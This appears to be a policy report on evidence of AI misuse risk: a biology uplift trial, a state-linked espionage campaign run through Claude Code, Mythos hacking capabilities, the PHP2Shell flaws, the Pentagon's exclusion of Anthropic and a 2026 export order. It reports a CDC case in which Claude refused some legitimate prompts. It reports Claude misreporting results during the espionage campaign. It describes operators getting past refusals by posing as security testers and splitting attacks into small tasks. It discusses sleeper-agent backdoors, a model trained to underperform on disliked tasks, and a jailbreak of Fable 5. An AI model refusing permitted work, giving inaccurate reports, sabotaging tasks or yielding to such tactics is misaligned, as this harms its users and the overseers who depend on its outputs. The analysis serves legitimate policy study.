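*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public uplift study in a physical biology laboratory, conducted in Massachusetts in summer 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, the kind of substitute NIST recommends.

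In a randomized trial, 77 participants were assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while another 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally screen dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' abilities, not their safeguards. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and the staff who judged their work did not know who had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

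The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that did meet the standard. One significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence by itself, but the group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

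After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose to analyze all the tasks together. They estimated that a model makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore that the models helped modestly, but they may have made no difference.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. The low completion rates are still informative, since about 95% of the people who had the best models of mid-2025 failed too.

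Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models also often gave incorrect DNA sequences, which a beginner may not notice.

The trial was easier than a real weapons project in that participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials secretly, and could do the tasks separately. It was harder in that they had only four hours a day and could not ask anyone for help. About 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who could judge a model's answers much better. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

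Models help beginners far more with biology on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is between three and four times as high; the study's figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. On one coding task, the average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778. On long written questions about virology, models made no clear difference. The two studies are compatible if models supply knowledge better than manual skill. In that case, models may most help someone who already has the skill but lacks a particular piece of knowledge.

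Developers' own assessments of later models are more cautious. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as reaching its lower biology threshold, which concerns existing weapons. In November, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. These are a company's judgements about its own products, and another laboratory trial with current models would be better evidence.

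### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a hacking operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

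The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They chose the targets, and Claude then mapped networks, searched for flaws, wrote and tested attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. It mostly used standard open-source security tools. The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security firms that were testing defences, and by dividing each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own.

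Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing Claude's findings and approving the attack. Claude also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

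Outside security researchers questioned the 80–90% figure and complained that they could not check the story. The report does not name victims, set out the evidence for blaming China, or include the network addresses and attack code samples that defenders usually share to help others look for the same intruder. If the 80–90% figure counts actions, it may exaggerate the model's importance, because software can run thousands of scans while a person picks one target. People also approved the main steps, such as moving from searching for flaws to exploiting them. The attack therefore seems better described as "semi-autonomous" than as "largely executed without human intervention", as Anthropic claimed.

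The report also cannot show how much Claude helped the attackers. A well-funded state group could have attacked 30 organisations without it. The model may have saved the group a lot of staff time, or let it reach more targets, but Anthropic gives no estimate of either. The company argues that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale. This is plausible, but the group in the report was professional enough to build its own attack system.

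Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and improved its detection. Its monitoring detected the group, but too late to prevent the successful break-ins. If the group had used a downloaded model, no vendor would have been monitoring its use. Anthropic has kept finding suspicious users. The German malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 group labels under the company's September 2026 report on misuse, but readers cannot tell from the labels alone what the groups did or whether they succeeded.

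### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could repair their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, urged policymakers to treat such models as "a national security risk requiring urgent action".

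Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities that public discussion often mixed up. An attacker needs both to find a flaw in software and to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed.

Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into an index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported in May that a version of GPT-5.5 for security work seemed just as powerful as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes such results partly to some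 testers having used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Several of the tests had also become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, is a useful comparison because its maintainers had already used other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

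The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. Testing a model on an undefended simulated network may make it look more dangerous than it would be against a bank.

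Uplift also depends on how much skill a user needs. Early users told Axios that people still had to direct such models and check their results. An unnamed person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos could find more flaws than earlier models, even with a weaker prompt, which lowers the barrier to entry. Both accounts can be true, since a model can need less guidance than before and still need some. No trial like the biology one appears to have measured how much a model of this kind helps a beginner break into a real network.

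Restricting one model gives defenders time to repair software before other developers catch up, but with a lead of only seven months, it cannot keep the ability from hostile actors for long. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Later sections cover the June 2026 export order on two successor models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government's classified benchmarks for hacking ability.

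### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 there was a race to fix a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that researchers noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024, but these went unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 the security firm Calif used AI to help build working exploits, which an outsider could use to run code on a website's server.

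*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did. According to Whittaker, people had already found the underlying bugs, and the new step was turning them into a working attack. That fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits. It also means that old bugs experts once dismissed as harmless may no longer be safe to ignore.

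The developers planned to keep the details secret until a fix was ready, but leaks forced them to release it early, on 21 October, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attacks to 17 October, four days earlier.

GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempts between 21 and 28 October on its sensors, which are servers set up to attract and record attacks. Only two succeeded, both from the same address and against machines that GreyNoise had deliberately left vulnerable. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reported on 26 October that no public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. Many attackers were apparently trying code that did not work, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of the danger.

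*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) likewise cites experts who said that most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos announced a successful attack and then withdrew the claim. As of about 26 October, the security analyst Sanabria knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but of no real breach.

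The PHP case is good evidence of what AI can help people do, but weak evidence of misuse, because the people known to have used AI were researchers who reported the flaws. Greig links some of the attempts to botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices, but gives no evidence that the attackers used a model.

The quiet outcome does not prove that the alarm was unnecessary either. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Quick repairs may have stopped attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, or the flaws may have been too hard to exploit. Sanabria favoured the second explanation, calling the flaws very tricky to exploit, but expected someone to work out a reliable exploit eventually. The precautions were also disruptive. Some websites shut down in advance, and banks in Japan went offline, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more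 complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell’s Attack Path*, reported that another flaw reopened the same route of attack in November.

### Which fears have come true since 2023

The 2023 order gave hacking and weapons as examples of what a dual-use foundation model might help people do. At the time, both uses were mainly predictions.

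The prediction about hacking has largely come true. The order described models that could automatically find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets, and Mythos Preview has done so. According to Anthropic, a state-linked group has used a weaker model to break into real organisations. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip points out that the *International AI Safety Report* discussed such risks in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 and described real incidents in 2026. But there appears to be no publicly known case of a mass attack that succeeded because the attackers had a model.

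The prediction about weapons remains unconfirmed. No one has publicly reported a biological attack that a model made possible, and the best trial found no significant benefit to beginners in completing the core laboratory work. In its January 2025 draft, NIST listed help with biological and chemical weapons as a potential future harm, in contrast to harms that were already happening, such as people using models to make sexual images of children.

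The lack of known cases is less reassuring for biology than for hacking. Hackers make hundreds of thousands of attempts in a week, and decoy servers and AI companies can record many of them. Very few people try to make a biological weapon, and they do it in secret, so the first public sign of success might be the attack itself. Governments therefore have to rely more on experiments to judge the biological risk, but a trial using models from mid-2025 cannot establish what people could do with those from late 2026.

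## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in 2026

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its products out of military systems. In US procurement law, the term means the risk that someone sabotages or manipulates a product the government relies on. Officials are usually concerned about foreign spies or hackers, but in this case they said that Anthropic itself, an American company, might turn its model Claude against the armed forces.

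Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in northern California ruled for the company on 27 August. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September.

### Two limits on use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Lin's August 2026 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance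 of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance that AI makes possible.

The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman said was illegal, nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides. The court's March *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarised the Pentagon's position as being that the department, not a private company, must judge what its AI tools can safely do.

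At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, the law behind the 2024 reporting proposal, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers the armed forces and the second that they cannot do without it.

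Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from paying for Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts. The formal designations followed on 3 March, one under each statute, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

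### Could Anthropic sabotage Claude?

The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had also been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable its technology, or change the model's behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. This closely resembles the danger BIS described in 2024, with the developer as the hostile actor. Michael also warned of hidden backdoors and of "drift", in which Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

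A developer has the most power before it delivers a model, because it controls the training and can plant a backdoor directly, as Anthropic's researchers did in the "sleeper agents" experiment. A developer can also affect a customer's work unintentionally. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, found that the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

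The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests. Judge Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a planted vulnerability. Her ruling was fair on the record before her, although research on backdoors suggests that ordinary tests often would miss one. The government could have cited that research, but the record contained nothing about how Anthropic might tamper with Claude.

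Updates give a vendor another opportunity to tamper with a model, though a smaller one than with most software. A phone company can change an app overnight, but according to Anthropic's undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model this way and has to train a complete replacement. The Pentagon then tests the new model and decides whether to install it. Each update therefore carries the same risk of a hidden backdoor as the first delivery, and a customer who distrusts the vendor can keep the old version. That customer's model will gradually become outdated, which is a real disadvantage in a fast-moving field but does not amount to sabotage.

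Once Claude is running in a national security system, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The government version includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms that the company could not enforce by technical means. Michael was also wrong about "drift", because a deployed model does not learn from new data and stays as it was when delivered.

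A fixed model, which its vendor cannot change after delivery, can still contain a backdoor. Anthropic could in principle have trained Claude to perform badly whenever a task looked like mass surveillance, and would then have needed no further access to the model. But the company would have had to plan this before delivery, and could not have reacted to a particular operation it disliked. Michael's description of a vendor interfering mid-battle fits a model running on the vendor's own servers much better than a fixed model.

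### What the government conceded

The government changed its argument as the case went on. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained how deployment works, Michael discussed only the risk in new versions in a second declaration. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". They now feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model in advance to reflect its own moral and policy views.

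Judge Lin concluded that the government had backed away from the main part of its risk assessment and that Anthropic "undisputedly" lacked backdoor access to deployed models. She also noted the government's concession that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. At a hearing in July, government lawyers had called such models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them, according to Fortune (2026). The inability to evaluate models is a serious problem for any military buyer, but it applies equally to models from the companies that the Pentagon kept as suppliers.

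That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and its rivals. The government said it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models". A buyer can reasonably weigh trust, particularly when it cannot inspect the product, but the evidence for distrust was thin. Before 2 March the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic, and it had given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, but never claimed to have found any.

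The designation also did little to prevent the sabotage that the government described. The law firm Wiley reports in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* that, according to Justice Department lawyers, a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon could forbid this separately. A coding assistant with a backdoor like that of the "sleeper agents" is one of the more realistic ways for a developer to harm the armed forces, and the designation under section 3252 did not block it.

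### The two statutes

The two laws use similar words, but they differ in whose conduct they cover and in how much warning they give the company.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law for the Defense Department | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, for executive agencies generally |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
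| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Products covered | Information technology for national security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Warning to the company | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |
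| Where the company can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Under both laws, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The official must also notify Congress. Neither law allows the Pentagon to forbid its suppliers from dealing with a company on unrelated business, and the government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to do so.

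The older law is narrower because it applies to national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or as an integral part of a weapon. An assistant that looks up truck manuals might fall outside that law, but it would much more easily fall within section 4713.

### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a component. Congress passed it because it feared hostile actors would exploit global supply chains, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly and argued for them over months of emails. In his memo, Michael treated the restrictions themselves as an "operational veto" that met the legal definition. Judge Lin thought this was plainly wrong because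 a contract term that both sides can read does not subvert anything.

The government also argued that a company this stubborn might later commit sabotage. She replied that many defence technology vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update. If asking awkward questions and bargaining hard were enough to make a vendor an adversary, the statute would place no real limit on the secretary.

The Pentagon had also skipped its own safeguards. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but the record contains no discussion of any. The Pentagon could have considered keeping the approved version of Claude and refusing new ones, or ending the contract in the ordinary way. Its regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

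She found that the official reasons were a pretext. Michael prepared the memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. This is strange behaviour towards a company that officials had just called an "unacceptable national security threat". It doesn't make sabotage impossible, though, and an agency may reasonably use a model to find software flaws even if it wouldn't use it for targeting.

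She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by punishing the company without first giving it a chance to respond. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some agencies won judgment because they had taken no final action. She repeated that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

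### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled against it

The appeals court considered only the designation under section 4713. The majority opinion, written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued use presented a risk covered by the statute (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

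The 2018 law does not require an adversary, and its list of dangers ends with the word "manipulate". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, points out that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. In ordinary English, to manipulate a thing can mean simply to control or operate it. In that sense, a supplier that influences what a military model may be used for could be manipulating its operation, whatever its motives and however openly it acts. The majority's result seems to depend on a reading roughly this broad, because nobody had shown that Anthropic was planning anything covert. Frazier objects that Congress's wording indicates a different kind of threat.

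The judges had suggested the same view in their questions in May. Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These remarks conflate unpredictability with tampering. The statute is about what a person may do to a product. Every large model is unpredictable, which makes tampering harder to detect but is not itself tampering.

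Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), she concluded that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action, and so did not reach the First Amendment question. The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that she argued Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk. This is probably an error, since that argument would have put her on the majority's side of the statutory question.

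On free speech, the two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's advocacy had caused its exclusion. Both accepted that the Constitution protects the advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. The majority, quoted in Reason, noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding. The Pentagon had still given it a large contract, and had kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term, so the majority concluded that the refusal, not the advocacy, had caused the exclusion.

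Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. Anthropic's restrictions had also been in place for two years without causing alarm. Talk of a supply chain risk began only after the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

The timing alone cannot settle this, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both the final refusal and a public criticism. The wording of the documents is better evidence. In his post, Hegseth complained about both the contract terms and "sanctimonious rhetoric", so each court could find support in it. The memo is harder to reconcile with the majority's view, because Michael would have had no need to mention the press in it if only the contract mattered.

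### Must a hostile actor mean harm?

The two statutes point to different answers on whether a vendor that limits or withdraws its product without malice is a hostile actor. The older statute seems to require bad intent, since it covers sabotage, malicious introduction and subversion by an adversary. The 2018 wording is more open. One can argue for a narrow reading on the ground that a general word at the end of a list should be interpreted in light of the words before it, so that "manipulate" means something like sabotage. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" where the earlier law had "an adversary". On the text alone, the broad reading is quite defensible.

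If an open restriction on use counts as manipulation, nearly every AI developer presents a supply chain risk, because most commercial AI services come with a usage policy. The secretary could then choose which developers to exclude. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

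The difference between open and hidden limits also favours the narrow reading. A buyer who knows about a restriction before signing can refuse it, negotiate, go elsewhere or plan around it, but nobody can plan around a secret backdoor. Ordinary contracting deals with known restrictions well enough. Secret backdoors are the reason to have a special security power, and that power is easier to justify if officials use it only where they have some ground to suspect concealment or malice.

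### Urgency and the missing notice

Section 4713 normally gives a company notice of the case against it and 30 days to reply. The Pentagon used an exception that lets an agency act first and complete these steps afterwards if its head finds that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action.

The Pentagon's notice reached Anthropic on 4 March and took effect immediately, according to Lawfare, a legal website. Anthropic (2026) stated in its opening brief that the written determination, dated 3 March, did not arrive until 19 March. By then the company had been in court for ten days. The Pentagon later reconsidered and sent its decision by early June, but the exclusion remained in place.

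The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which makes the urgency doubtful. A 30-day notice period would have taken up a sixth of that time, and officials could have begun preparing replacements during it. If they feared that Anthropic would disable Claude in the middle of a battle, the most dangerous period was the phase-out itself, when the company had most reason to be angry and the armed forces still depended on Claude.

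Judge Lin found no urgency in her case, because the remaining concern was about future versions of Claude and the Pentagon decides when to install those. Secrecy was no obstacle either, since the government had filed its whole record publicly. She relied on several D.C. Circuit decisions, including one from 18 August about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". In that decision, the court held that the government must show a company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before applying such a label, unless there is a particular need for speed.

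The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the immediate exclusion of Anthropic five weeks later. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court held an immediate exclusion on urgent national security grounds to be lawful under the 2018 act. When the same three judges refused to suspend the designation in April, they contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

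A sabotaged model would do more harm in a war, which is a good reason for judges to be careful about ordering the Pentagon to keep a model that might be sabotaged. But a war is not evidence that sabotage was likely, or that taking a month to hear from Anthropic would have made it more likely. A short written exchange might have corrected the error about backdoor access before the Pentagon acted on it. Officials could have stopped new installations of Claude in the meantime, since they control those.

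### The best case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's position is stronger when it rests on the difficulty of inspecting a model rather than on the claim about remote sabotage. An engineer can take a faulty pump apart, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights and be sure what it will do, and tests can miss a backdoor. The buyer therefore depends on the developer's good faith more than it does with most equipment. A developer that believes certain military uses are wrong, and that shapes its models' values through training, has a motive and the means to make them less useful for those purposes. It might do so with good intentions and without telling anyone.

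Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a related argument that does not depend on predicting sabotage. Thayer, who also filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, says that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Commanders need to know when they plan an operation that a tool will be available, and they cannot wait for a company's approval during a missile attack. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their red lines.

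Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The executive made the remark to a software vendor, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use. It is unclear from the record what the executive asked. The question could have been whether Claude was capable of the task, which a responsible supplier ought to raise.

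Ending only its own contract might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted, because other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the department. This is a fair practical argument for a wider exclusion, but Judge Lin answered that the argument did not appear in the memo and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, also observes that the department used a rarely invoked statute when it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

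These arguments justify choosing a different supplier, and perhaps requiring contractors on sensitive systems to do the same. A military customer should not have to buy a tool whose terms it considers unworkable, and Anthropic had offered several times to help it move to another vendor. The arguments give much less support to the claim that Anthropic was a likely saboteur. The government presented no incident or technical demonstration, so its evidence shows only that sabotage by the company was possible in principle. The arguments do not support ordering civilian agencies to drop Claude or forbidding defence suppliers from using it in unrelated work.

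### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, though, and full courts rarely rehear panel decisions. The petition was still pending on 20 November, and the court does not appear to have ruled by 5 December.

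The panel's decision did not overturn Judge Lin's, which concerned the 2010 law and the wider orders of 27 February. For now the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but it has lost in court on the designation under the 2010 law and on the order for its suppliers to stop all dealings with Anthropic.

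## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, three months after the Pentagon excluded Claude from military systems, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards and government researchers had tested them.

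The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic would tamper with Claude. The Commerce Department feared that someone would get around the safeguards on a working model and use it for cyberattacks.

### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, which the company considered better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

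On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

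The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed blocked even though it had the stronger safeguards, presumably because officials could choose who used Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day.

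### Conflicting accounts

The government does not appear to have published any evidence for the order. According to Freifeld of Reuters, Lutnick warned in his letter of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. This wording repeats the legal test for such an order. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

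*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) includes a fuller account from the White House adviser David Sacks. Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly issued the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that such assessments are the job of CAISI, the government's AI testing body.

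On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that found a few minor software flaws, all already known. After two weeks of work with Amazon and the government, the company said that Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. The first statement had not mentioned this code. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code.

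Other explanations come from unnamed people. Semafor's sources, cited by Nolan, said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the reason for the suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Repairing Fable 5 would not have strengthened those defences. But the department lifted the order after a repair, which fits Sacks's version better.

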